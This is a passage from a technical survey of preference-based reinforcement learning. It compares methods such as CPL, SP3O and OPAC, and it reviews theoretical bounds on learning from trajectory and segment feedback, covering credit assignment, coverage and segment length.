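Two practical problems remain. With continuous actions, such as motor commands, finding the highest-valued action requires a separate search. An unconstrained network can also return values that are not the advantages of any policy. Hejna and colleagues solve both problems in contrastive preference learning (CPL) by writing the advantage in terms of the policy.

They use maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. It maximises

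$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then spreads its choices over the actions in proportion to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. If $V^*(s)$ is $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the sum (or integral) of these terms over all actions, dividing by that sum gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\alpha}\right) = \exp\left(\frac{A^*(s,a)}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s).$$

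The advantage of an action is thus a scaled log-probability. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ turns the regret model into a loss for the policy itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}} = -\log \frac{\exp S_\theta(\sigma^+)}{\exp S_\theta(\sigma^+) + \exp S_\theta(\sigma^-)}, \qquad S_\theta(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

A segment gets a high score if the policy would probably have taken the same actions. Training makes the actions in preferred segments more likely relative to those in rejected ones. The method needs no reward model, no estimate of long-run value and no reinforcement-learning stage.

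Because probabilities must add up to one in every state, the log-probabilities of any policy, scaled by $\alpha$, are the exact advantages for some reward function. For example, if the reward is $\alpha \log \pi$ itself, the best policy is $\pi$. With limited data, CPL may learn the best policy for the wrong reward, but it can't learn an inconsistent set of advantages.

It can, however, put probability on actions that nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a state with three actions, where the judge compares only the first two and likes them equally. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% fit these answers, and so do 10%, 10% and 80%. To discourage the second solution, they multiply the rejected segment's score by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Raising the probability of both recorded actions then lowers the loss. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and $\alpha$ at 1, the first solution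 has a loss of 0.88 and the second 1.43.

They tested CPL on six Meta-World tasks, using 64-step segments from half-trained policies that succeeded about 50% of the time. They labelled the comparisons using the estimated advantages of a fully trained policy. One type of dataset had 20,000 segments and 10,000 comparisons, with each segment in a single pair. Another had 2,500 segments and a label for every possible pair, or about three million comparisons.

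With one comparison per segment, CPL did better than all earlier methods on five of the six tasks, often far better than P-IQL. When the policies worked from camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks. With a label for every pair, CPL beat P-IQL on four of the six image tasks and tied on a fifth. It also consistently did better than a policy that copied only the recordings with the highest true returns, so it was not just imitating the best behaviour in the data. On images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours and used 2.1 million parameters, compared with 16.5 hours and 9.6 million parameters for P-IQL.

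CPL seems to need many comparisons. When Hejna and colleagues increased the number of comparisons per segment in a set of 5,000 segments, CPL improved on every task but one. P-IQL gained less and sometimes got worse, though they did not retune its reward model for the additional comparisons. In the PAWS benchmark, which had at most 500 comparisons, CPL did worse than P-IQL on average.

Results with human judges were mixed. On four locomotion datasets from Kim and colleagues with 100 or 500 human answers each, CPL averaged 85 points, P-IQL 80 and Preference Transformer 88. CPL led by more than 20 points on one Hopper dataset and trailed Preference Transformer by 28 on one Walker2d dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the answers for that Walker2d dataset did not follow the regret model, because a single person gave them all by following rules planned in advance.

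### Three related methods

The test of CPL with human answers used a first stage taken from *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (DPPO; An, Lee and colleagues, 2023). A network first learns to predict which of two whole segments a person would prefer. It then labels many more pairs, and the policy trains on those labels. Because the predictor takes whole segments both in training and in use, it never has to score a single step. DPPO then scores a policy on a segment by how close its actions are to the recorded ones, while CPL uses log-probabilities. Both scores sum or average one term per step, so policy training still has to spread a judgement about the whole segment over its steps.

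*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) removes the reward network but keeps the long-run values. Rearranging the usual definition of $Q$ gives the reward that a set of values implies:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right].$$

The method trains $Q$ directly on the comparisons by putting this implied reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, then derives a policy from $Q$. This removes the need for a separate reward network and its settings. But the comparisons constrain the implied rewards only through their sum over a segment, as they do the outputs of an ordinary reward model.

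*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho and colleagues, 2025) corrects a different weakness. CPL scores every action as though the best policy would take over afterwards. Recordings often come from several policies of different quality, and a good action by a clumsy policy may lead nowhere. Cho and colleagues therefore measure regret against what the policy $\mu$ that made the recording would go on to achieve:

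$$V^*(s) - Q^{\mu}(s,a) = -\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^k\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid s_k)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid s_k)\big)\right],$$

where $s_k$ is the state $k$ steps later. The first term is CPL's regret. The second adds a penalty for how much $\mu$ will keep departing from the best policy, and it vanishes when $\mu$ is the best policy. Without it, a learner may attribute a poor result to the recorded action when the real cause was the policy's later conduct. The correction requires knowing, or guessing, which policy produced each segment, and it still leaves one judgement per segment to divide among the steps.

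### Whether direct training avoids the credit problem

Hejna and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty of the reinforcement-learning stage to temporal credit assignment, and CPL removes that stage. But the same problem arises when fitting a model to segment comparisons, which CPL still does. Like the loss used to fit a reward model, CPL's loss constrains a sum over each segment, but of log-probabilities instead of rewards.

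The two-step example makes this visible. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the policy chooses the good action at steps one and two, and set $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ to 1. If the judge prefers good-good to bad-bad 95% of the time, the CPL loss without $\lambda$ is lowest whenever

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} + \log\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = 3.$$

All three policies below satisfy this condition, so they have the same loss. The true value of a good action is 2 at step one and 1 at step two.

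| Log-odds of good at each step | Good at step 1 | Good at step 2 | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 (correct) | 88% | 73% | 2.49 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 82% | 82% | 2.45 |
| −1 and 4 | 27% | 98% | 1.52 |

The third policy usually makes the wrong choice at step one. The comparison in this example contains both options at both steps, so there are no unrecorded actions, unlike in the three-action example of Hejna and colleagues.

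Requiring a policy's action probabilities to add up to one in each state removes part of the ambiguity. An ordinary utility model has four step values here, and after one comparison they can still change in three independent ways without affecting the predicted preference. Two of these raise or lower the values of both actions in a state together. The constraint removes these offsets, which cause errors when an optimiser treats advantages as rewards. It doesn't remove the third change, which moves credit from one step to the other.

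In robot control, normalisation helps even less with dividing credit among a segment's steps. States seldom repeat, so normalisation links a recorded action only to alternatives that nobody recorded in that state. The policy can make one action in a preferred segment less likely and another more likely, adjust the probabilities of unrecorded actions to compensate, and leave the segment's score unchanged.

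The factor $\lambda$, which Hejna and colleagues introduced for another purpose, gives some protection because it favours policies that make the recorded behaviour likely. The three policies in the table produce one of the two recorded segments 68%, 70% and 28% of the time, so $\lambda$ counts against the third policy and slightly favours the even split over the correct policy. As before, an even split would also favour any mistake in the better segment.

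More varied comparisons solve the problem properly, and the proof relies on normalisation. Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the best policy if a judge who follows the regret model makes unlimited comparisons of all possible segments of a given length. Two policies that both fit all these answers must agree on the relative probabilities of any two segments. Under both policies, the probabilities of a segment's possible last actions sum to one, so summing over those actions removes the last step and shows that the policies also agree on a segment one step shorter. Repeating the argument shows that they must agree on single steps.

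With varied data, direct training can also stitch. If the data contain the two comparisons that determined the step values earlier, good-bad and bad-good each against bad-bad, CPL sets the log-odds of the good action to 2 at step one and 1 at step two. Unlike PAWS, it then makes the good action more likely at both steps, although no recorded segment contains both good actions. CPL therefore depends on informative comparisons to assign credit, much as step-value methods do, but it doesn't add errors by bootstrapping from wrong values.

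### Letting the judge look beyond the segment

The methods so far mostly learn from fixed recordings. SP3O, by Assmus and colleagues, trains online and collects new comparisons after every round of updates. It also replaces the regret model, because people may not know what the best policy would do. The judge has to estimate only how well the policy on screen will carry on. For an $L$-step segment, the judge's score is

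$$G(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1} \gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(s_L,a_L), \qquad \hat{Q}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s,a) + \xi,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the segment. The judge's error $\xi$ can take any value between $-\nu$ and $\nu$. The probability of preferring one segment is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also tried a similar score, which adds the partial return to the best return still achievable from the segment's final state. The regret model matched or beat it on the delivery data, though that score assumed the best policy rather than the current one. People gave the final state a weight of 0.94, which supports including a terminal value. They also partly allowed for a good starting state, but this should not matter much to SP3O. A bonus or penalty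 that depends only on the starting state is unrelated to the actions the policy then chooses, so it averages out over fresh segments and adds only noise.

The theory treats each segment as a complete short episode. Its starting states follow the distribution of the points where the algorithm cuts the policy's trajectories, with later cuts counting for less because of the discount. Steps before the last pay the normal reward, and the last step pays $Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$, the long-run value from there on. If $J(\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi_\theta$ in the full task and $J_L(\theta)$ its expected return in the short episodes, Assmus and colleagues prove that when $\pi_{\text{ref}} = \pi_\theta$,

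$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^L}\,\nabla_\theta J_L(\theta).$$

Improving the policy on segments moves it in the same direction as improving it on the full task. The gradient depends on how often the policy visits each state and on the long-run value of each action there. The choice of starting states preserves the visit frequencies, and the terminal value preserves the action values. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 20-step segments, the two gradients differ by a factor of about 5.5, which changes only the size of the update.

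To estimate this gradient, SP3O asks the judge about each pair several times and converts the answers into a score difference $D$. If 45 of 50 answers favour the first segment, $D$ is $\log(45/5)$, or about 2.2. The algorithm then raises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i \prod_{k=1}^{L} \frac{\pi_\theta(a^1_{i,k} \mid s^1_{i,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^1_{i,k} \mid s^1_{i,k})}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a^2_{i,k} \mid s^2_{i,k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^2_{i,k} \mid s^2_{i,k})},$$

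where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy before the current update. The ratios correct for the growing difference between the policy and the one that made the segments, and limits on each ratio keep the updates small. At the first update all the ratios equal 1, so every action in the first segment gets the same weight, $D$. SP3O is thus also a segment-level update. It never divides a judgement among steps, and relies on a large supply of fresh segments in which good and bad actions occur in different combinations.

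### How long the segments should be

With probability $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated return $J_L$ is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\log(2/\delta)}{N_{\text{seen}}}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu,$$

where $N_{\text{seen}}$ is the total number of steps the judge views. Longer segments increase the first term, because the same viewing time then covers fewer of them. They shrink the second, because the judge's guess about the future comes later and the discount reduces its weight.

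Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.99, $\delta$ is 5% and the judge views 10,000 steps. Going from 5-step to 50-step segments raises the first term from 4.3 to 13.6 and lowers the second from $0.96\nu$ to $0.61\nu$. The longer segments give a smaller error bound only if $\nu$ exceeds about 27, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100. With 100,000 steps, this threshold falls to about 8. The formula bounds the error in the estimated return, not in the gradient that the algorithm follows, so it is more a guide to the trade-off than a way to calculate the best length.

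An experiment with the simulated robot HalfCheetah is consistent with this. Assmus and colleagues tested segments of 5 to 40 steps under six limits on how many steps the judge could view, the largest 32 times the smallest, and averaged the results over 4,000 random seeds. The best segment length increased with the number of steps the judge could view.

### SP3O on robots and a language model

Assmus and colleagues compared SP3O with Online DPO, P3O and ZPG, which all train a policy on comparisons of full trajectories. Online DPO and P3O come from language-model training, and ZPG compares the policy with slightly altered copies of itself. They ran each method for 100 updates on three simulated robots, with different episode lengths and 100 random seeds per setting.

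As episodes grew longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose for Ant and Swimmer and held steady for HalfCheetah. Online DPO also improved on Ant but got worse on the other two robots, P3O got worse only on Swimmer, and ZPG got worse on all three. In the longest episodes, SP3O outperformed every other method on each robot with at least one of the three segment lengths tried, although choosing the best of three lengths after the fact gives SP3O some advantage.

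The comparison showed the judge the same number of steps for Online DPO, P3O and SP3O, but SP3O received more judgements. In 1,000-step episodes, Online DPO and P3O used 45 pairs of trajectories per update, while SP3O used the same number of steps to make 2,250 pairs of 20-step segments. With 50 answers per pair, SP3O received 112,500 answers per update and more than 11 million over the whole run, 50 times as many as the other two. Equal viewing time is fair if watching takes up most of a judge's effort, but each answer takes effort too.

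The simulated judge also had information that no human viewer could see. For $\hat{Q}$, it used the rewards that the agent went on to collect after the segment. The experiment therefore shows that SP3O can use such judgements well, but not that people can supply them.

The language-model experiment trained GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, to write less toxic text without changing the model much. At each training step, the model wrote two continuations of up to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of eight prompts. Online DPO and P3O compared whole continuations. SP3O split them into sentences and compared random pairs of sentences, using an automatic toxicity classifier to judge them. For a given amount of change to the model, SP3O reduced toxicity more than Online DPO and about as much as P3O. When continuations could run to 128 or 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity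 in fewer training steps, while the other two methods slowed down. All three kept a similar balance between toxicity and change to the model.

This experiment did not test the terminal value, because the classifier scored each sentence by itself, without estimating what might follow. The task hardly needs such an estimate, since an insult is toxic whatever comes after it. But in a proof or a long argument, a sentence may be good only because of what it makes possible later, and a judge who sees only that sentence would miss this.

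SP3O also needs new answers throughout training, so it cannot learn from a fixed set of comparisons. Assmus and colleagues suggest using another AI system as the judge, or a preference model trained on a smaller number of human answers. They concede that such a model may bring back some of the problems of a reward model. Either substitute would also have to predict how the current policy will continue after the segment ends, even as training changes that policy.

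## How much missing step-level feedback costs in theory

PAWS and SP3O never divide a judgement among steps. Taranovic and colleagues consider this necessary because they regard the step values produced by segment training as arbitrary. Another view is that learning step values from totals is sound and only needs more data. Several recent theorems are relevant, and their conclusions depend on how noisy the labels are, who recorded the data and how the learner uses its fitted rewards.

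### One label per trajectory

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study an offline learner that gets one number per trajectory. Each trajectory has $H$ steps (the horizon), and each step earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, so the return, which is the sum of these rewards, lies between 0 and $H$. All $n$ trajectories were generated by a single Markov policy $\mu$, which chooses each action from the current state alone. Each trajectory's label $Y$ is noisy, but its average equals the true return.

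The coefficient $C(\pi)$ measures how well the data cover another policy $\pi$. It is the largest value, over all steps and state-action pairs, of the probability that $\pi$ reaches the state and takes the action at that step, divided by the same probability under $\mu$. If $C(\pi)$ is 10, no state-action pair is more than ten times as common under $\pi$ as in the data at any step.

Their algorithm, OPAC, alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. To evaluate policy $\pi_k$, it searches for a step reward $r$ and a long-run value function $f$ at the same time, by minimising

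$$\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\sum_h f_h(s_h,\pi_k) - f_h(s_h,a_h)\Big] + \beta\,B(\pi_k,r,f) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Big(Y - \sum_h r_h(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_D$ is an average over the dataset, and $f_h(s,\pi_k)$ is the average of $f_h$ over the actions $\pi_k$ might take. The last term makes the rewards add up to the labels. The middle term, $B$, penalises values that don't fit the rewards, since the value at one step should equal the reward there plus the value at the next. The first term estimates how much better $\pi_k$ is than the recorded behaviour. Minimising it makes the evaluation pessimistic, because among the explanations that fit the data about equally well, OPAC picks one that makes $\pi_k$ look bad.

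OPAC then shifts the policy towards actions with high values,

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s)\exp\big(f_k(s,a)/\eta\big),$$

and fits the reward and values again for the new policy. At the end it draws one of the policies at random for each episode.

Ren and Xie assume that the candidate reward functions include the true one and that the candidate value functions are rich enough. After enough rounds, the gap in expected return between the learned policy and the best policy $\pi^*$ is then at most about $H^2\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, where $H$ is the horizon. About $H^4 C(\pi^*)/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are therefore enough to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The data required to learn from totals grows as a power of the horizon, not exponentially.

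They also prove that some problems need on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with any algorithm. In their hard case, the agent chooses between two actions at each of $H$ steps, and one earns slightly more, by $\Delta$. The choice never affects the next state. The recording policy picks each action with probability $1/2$, so $C$ is at most 2. The label is $H$ with probability equal to the return divided by $H$, and otherwise 0. A better action at one step raises that probability by only $\Delta/H$.

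For learners that see every step's reward, Ren and Xie cite a 2021 lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. They conclude that learning without step rewards requires more data by a factor of $H$, which is 64 times as much for 64-step trajectories. If the acceptable error is a tenth of the highest possible return, the formulas give 409,600 trajectories without step rewards and 6,400 with them. These figures leave out the constants. With the constant from the proof, the lower bound for this case is only 0.4 trajectories. The theorems therefore describe how the amount of data needed grows, but they don't predict how many labels a robot task needs.

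Much of the difficulty in the hard case comes from the noisy labels. A label that is either 0 or $H$ has a variance of about $H^2/4$. If every step instead gave a random reward of 0 or 1 and the label were their sum, the variance would be about $H/4$. A standard regression calculation shows that the learner would then need on the order of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories for the same chain, compared with $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ if it saw each reward. The gap is still a factor of $H$, but both numbers are smaller than in the hard case. If the labels were exact returns, 65 sufficiently varied trajectories would be enough to find the better action at all 64 steps, because they give 65 linear equations for the 64 differences and one constant.

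The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than Ren and Xie suggest. Their upper bound leaves out a factor of the logarithm of the number of candidate functions. The hard case needs exponentially many candidate rewards in $H$, so this logarithm is proportional to $H$. With that factor included, the upper bound for the hard case is of order $H^5/\varepsilon^2$, a factor of $H$ above the lower bound.

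### Why errors that cancel can be harmless

None of this requires the learned step values to be correct. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this is because the errors cancel.

Suppose a driver goes from home to a junction by the north or south road, then on to work by the east or west street. The learned reward overrates the north road by 3, underrates the east street by 3, and is right about the other two. Its totals for north-east and south-west trips are correct. But if the driver chooses the street independently of the road, the errors can be detected from the labels, because the data also include north-west trips, which the learned reward overrates by 3, and south-east trips, which it underrates by 3.

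A reward that fits such data can be wrong in only one way. For example, it may overrate both roads by 3 and underrate both streets by 3. Every route then still has the right total, so a planner that adds up these values picks the best route. This is potential-based shaping again, with a potential of 3 at the junction.

The same reasoning applies at every state of a longer task. Under a Markov policy, what follows a state is independent of how the agent got there. If the accumulated error before the state varied from one trajectory to the next, the later errors could not keep cancelling it. States where it does vary must therefore be rare in the data, and coverage limits how much more often a new policy can visit them. Ren and Xie use a sharpened version of the resulting inequality. If $g$ is the error in the step values, then

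$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big]\Big)^2 \le H\,C(\pi)\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g(s_h,a_h)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The left-hand side is the error in the new policy's estimated return. The right-hand side contains the squared error in the totals of recorded trajectories, and training makes this squared error small.

Most earlier analyses of learning from preferences required every trajectory of the new policy to be reasonably common in the data. If the data come from random choices in a chain of 64 two-way decisions, each trajectory has a probability of 1 in $2^{64}$, yet $C$ is at most 2 for every policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that, with good coverage, learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from powers of $H$. They argue that any larger gap in experiments probably comes from the algorithms.

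They also extend what Knox and colleagues showed about the best policy's advantages: the advantage function of any policy works as a reward. For two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$,

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_h A^{\mu}(s_h,a_h)\Big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return. Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that collects the most advantage also has the highest return. The long-run value $Q^{\mu}$ does not have this property, because adding it up over an episode counts a late reward again at every earlier step. Jia and colleagues construct a problem in which using it as a reward costs at least a third of the highest possible return.

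The cancelling argument requires good coverage, a reward that depends only on the current step, and data from a single Markov policy. The reward condition fails if the judge's opinion of a street depends on which road came before it. The argument also doesn't cover a utility model that takes the history as input, such as Preference Transformer. Such a model can make a different error on the same street after each road, so correct totals on two routes no longer constrain the total on a third.

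### Data from several demonstrators

Suppose two drivers each recorded half the trips. One always takes the north road and then the east street, and the other always takes the south road and then the west street. Each road and street appears in half the trips, so $C$ is at most 2 for every policy. But the errors of $+3$ on the north road and $-3$ on the east street now cancel in every recorded trip, so the labels contain no evidence that the north-west route is overrated by 3. Each driver follows a Markov policy, but in the pooled data the street depends on the road. The two-step example with only good-good and bad-bad segments breaks the condition in the same way.

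The PAWS datasets, recorded by four saved copies of a policy, generally violate this condition too. The path a robot arm took to its position is evidence about which copy is controlling it, and so about what it will do next. If the copies never reached the same states, the state alone would identify the copy and the condition would hold, but their trajectories would share no states at which they could be stitched together. Mixed data therefore weaken the guarantee where demonstrators reach the same state and then act differently, which is where stitching could help most.

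Part of the guarantee still holds, because the inequality can be applied to one demonstrator at a time. If the best copy supplied a quarter of the trajectories, the mean squared error of the totals on those trajectories is at most four times the overall error. The inequality then bounds the error for any policy that this copy covers well. The estimated returns are therefore reliable for policies that resemble a single demonstrator, but may not be for policies that combine several.

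### From returns to comparisons

Ren and Xie extend their result to comparisons of two trajectories. They use a Bradley-Terry model of the judge that multiplies the return difference by $\gamma$, so a higher $\gamma$ means a more consistent judge. The only change to OPAC is that the usual comparison loss replaces the squared error on the labels. According to the paper, the bound depends on $H$ and $C$ as before, up to constants that depend on the comparison model.

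Those constants grow with the range of returns, though, and one of them grows exponentially. The number of comparisons that the guarantee requires is multiplied by about $1 + 1/\alpha$, where

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac{2}{\gamma^2}\left(e^{\gamma H} + 2 + e^{-\gamma H}\right).$$

When $\gamma = 1$, $1/\alpha$ is about 300 if returns range from 0 to 5, 44,000 if they range from 0 to 10, and $10^{28}$ if they range from 0 to 64. Lowering $\gamma$ reduces $1/\alpha$ only up to a point, because it also makes the judge's answers noisier. $1/\alpha$ is smallest when $\gamma$ is about $2.4/H$, but it is still about $4.6H^2$ there, which raises the requirement from order $H^4$ to order $H^6$. A second constant grows roughly in proportion to $\gamma H$ and matters little by comparison.

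The exponential factor comes from comparisons in which one trajectory is almost always preferred. With $\gamma$ at 1, a judge picks the worse of two trajectories about once in 22,000 times if their returns differ by 10, and once in 163,000 times if they differ by 12, so it takes an enormous number of answers to tell a difference of 10 from a difference of 12. Jia and colleagues also find an exponential factor, and regard it as a basic property of the Bradley-Terry model. But the formula for $\alpha$ allows for every pair differing by the full range. Two long trajectories with similar returns still make an informative pair, so the bound can be far too pessimistic for a dataset with many close comparisons.

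### What shorter segments buy

Shorter segments have a smaller range of total rewards, so they might avoid the exponential. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, test this idea mathematically for online learning. They divide each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and give the agent feedback at the end of each. In one version the feedback is the sum of the segment's noisy rewards. In the other it is a thumbs up or down, and the probability of a thumbs up is the logistic function of the segment's total reward. They measure how much less return the agent gets while learning than it would by always following the best policy.

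For feedback that sums the rewards in each segment, Du and colleagues give algorithms whose losses are nearly optimal in terms of $H$ and the number of segments, $m$. The best achievable loss does not depend on $m$. One plausible reason is that comparing policies requires only their total returns, which sums over long segments measure as directly as sums over short ones.

With thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback, the upper bound on the loss contains the factor $\exp(H r_{\max}/2m)$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $m$ is the number of segments it is divided into, and rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. The lower bound contains almost the same factor, so no algorithm can avoid it. The factor shrinks quickly as the segments get shorter. For an episode of 64 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.5$, it falls from about 8.9 million with one segment to about 7.4 with eight.

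| Segments per episode | Steps per segment | Factor in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 8.9 million |
| 4 | 16 | 55 |
| 8 | 8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 1 | 1.3 |

The logistic curve is almost flat for very high or very low totals. The judge then gives nearly every segment the same answer, so a slightly better action has no visible effect on the answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the analysis to rewards that are linear in a set of features, where the exponential dependence on segment length is also unavoidable.

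A thumbs up depends on one segment's total, which may be extreme, while a comparison depends on the difference between two totals, which may be small even for long segments. The table therefore probably overstates how much preference-based learning would gain from shorter segments. Shorter segments also require more answers per episode and, as the SP3O bound shows, make the judge guess more about what comes next.

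The result for sums is consistent with the extra factor of $H$ that Ren and Xie found, because the two problems differ. Du and colleagues add independent noise at each step, so the variance of a total grows in proportion to its length, while in Ren and Xie's hard case it grows with the square of the length. The agent in Du and colleagues' problem also learns one reward per state-action pair regardless of episode length, whereas in the chain every additional step adds something new to learn.

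### When totals are not enough

All the positive results so far assume that a trajectory's quality is the sum of its step rewards. Ren and Xie show that without this assumption, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps $H$. Suppose a task succeeds only if the agent takes the right one of two actions at every step, and the label records only whether it succeeded. If the policy that collected the data chose actions at random, a trajectory succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, so nearly all the labels are failures. To bring the expected loss below one eighth, where success is worth 1, any learner needs at least $2^{H-2}$ trajectories. For 64 steps that is about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, even though $C$ is only 2 for the best policy. With feedback at each step, a single trajectory would be enough to identify every right action.

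Better recordings change this completely, because a demonstrator who is right 95% of the time at each step completes all 64 steps in about one attempt in 27, and one success shows the right action at every step. For tasks of this kind, it matters whether the data contain whole successful trajectories, not only the right steps somewhere.

Ren and Xie also identify outcomes other than sums that remain learnable. Their guarantee for these depends on how well the outcomes distinguish different step rewards, measured by the ratio

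$$\kappa = \sup_{r \ne r'} \frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(r_h - r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[(R(\tau;r) - R(\tau;r'))^2\big]},$$

where $R(\tau;r)$ is the outcome of trajectory $\tau$ under step rewards $r$. This is a stricter requirement than the one for sums. If two reward functions differ only by shaping that leaves every total unchanged, $\kappa$ is infinite, although the confusion would do no harm in an ordinary sum.

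Even sums of rewards can be hard to learn from for some reward functions. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which the agent knows how its actions change the state, and the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of $d$ features. An agent that sees each step's reward can learn a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best in about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, but one that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in $d$.

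Chen and colleagues also have a positive result for online learning. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}} H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, times a factor for the size of the function classes. The coefficient $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well the best possible data distribution could cover all policies at once. As in the offline theorems, whether a problem is tractable depends on coverage.

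### Fitting the reward once and trusting it

OPAC fits a new reward for every policy it evaluates. The standard pipeline fits its reward model once and then trusts it. Jia and colleagues analyse a version of this simpler recipe, in which half the data serve to fit the reward and the other half receive the labels. An offline algorithm then trains on the labelled half. With returns between 0 and 1, the learned reward adds an error of about

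$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi \in \Pi} C(\pi)}{n}},$$

where $\Pi$ contains every policy that the algorithm might return. The data must therefore cover all of these policies, not just the best one, because the optimiser may settle on a policy whose return looks high only because the reward model is wrong about it.

A reward model with a small average error can still lead the optimiser to a bad policy. Suppose an action appears in one of every 10,000 trajectories and the model overrates it by 10, but makes no other mistakes. The mean squared error of the trajectory totals is only 0.01. A policy that always takes this action looks 10 points better than it is, so the optimiser will choose it even if it is 9 points worse than the best alternative.

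Pessimism guards against this by considering other reward functions that fit the data almost as well. With the two drivers, one reward function overrates the north-west route by 3 and another underrates it by 3, and both match every label. A pipeline that learns the first may send the car north-west. A pessimistic learner scores the route with the second and chooses it only if it still beats the recorded routes. It may therefore reject a stitched route that is better than the recorded ones.

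The algorithms in the standard pipeline have some protection. Implicit Q-Learning, for example, stays close to recorded actions, but it has no term for uncertainty about the reward. Averaging three reward models, as Tu and colleagues do, reduces some errors but does not make the reward estimate pessimistic. The theorem for OPAC therefore shows that the data can contain enough information to learn from totals, but not that the standard pipeline extracts that information.

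Chen and colleagues show that online learning can fail when an agent first fits a reward and then uses it to explore optimistically. A wrong reward can keep the agent away from the states where it would collect the data to correct the mistake, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Their own algorithm avoids this problem by choosing the reward and the long-run values together.

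## Whether segment updates win by consistency or by averaging

According to the theorems, an agent can learn a good policy from step values fitted to totals. But in an experiment by Taranovic and colleagues, a policy trained on a model's step values did clearly worse than one trained on the same model's segment scores. They attribute the difference to consistency, because PAWS uses its model on whole segments, as in training. Averaging could also explain it, because a segment's score adds up 64 step values, and random errors in these values partly cancel in the sum, whatever the model was trained on.

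If segment updates work better because they use the same unit that people compare, policy updates should use that unit. If they work better because averaging reduces errors, an algorithm can instead keep a separate value for each step and smooth out the errors, which would still let it weight good and bad steps differently.

### How far averaging reduces errors

Suppose each learned step value is the true value plus an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average error over $N$ steps then has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, which is $\sigma/8$ for 64 steps. PAWS uses totals, not averages, but for segments of equal length the two differ only by a constant factor, which the choice of $\lambda$ absorbs.

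Averaging can make a large difference. Suppose every step in a good segment is worth 0.05 more than every step in a bad one, and the errors are normally distributed with $\sigma = 0.2$. A step from the good segment then gets a higher learned value than a step from the bad one only 57% of the time, but the good segment gets the higher average 92% of the time.

Averaging adds error when a segment mixes good and bad actions. If the true values within a segment have a standard deviation of $\nu$, the segment's average typically differs from a step's true value by $\sqrt{\nu^2 + \sigma^2/64}$, while the step's own learned value differs from it by $\sigma$. The average is therefore more accurate when the true values vary less within the segment than the errors do.

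The PAWS data favour averaging, because each segment came from one of four policies of very different skill. Taranovic and colleagues concede that single-step weights would probably do better if the noise were independent across actions. Averaging explains this easily, but so does ambiguity about the step values, because independent noise would put good and bad actions together in many different combinations, and the comparisons would then determine those values better.

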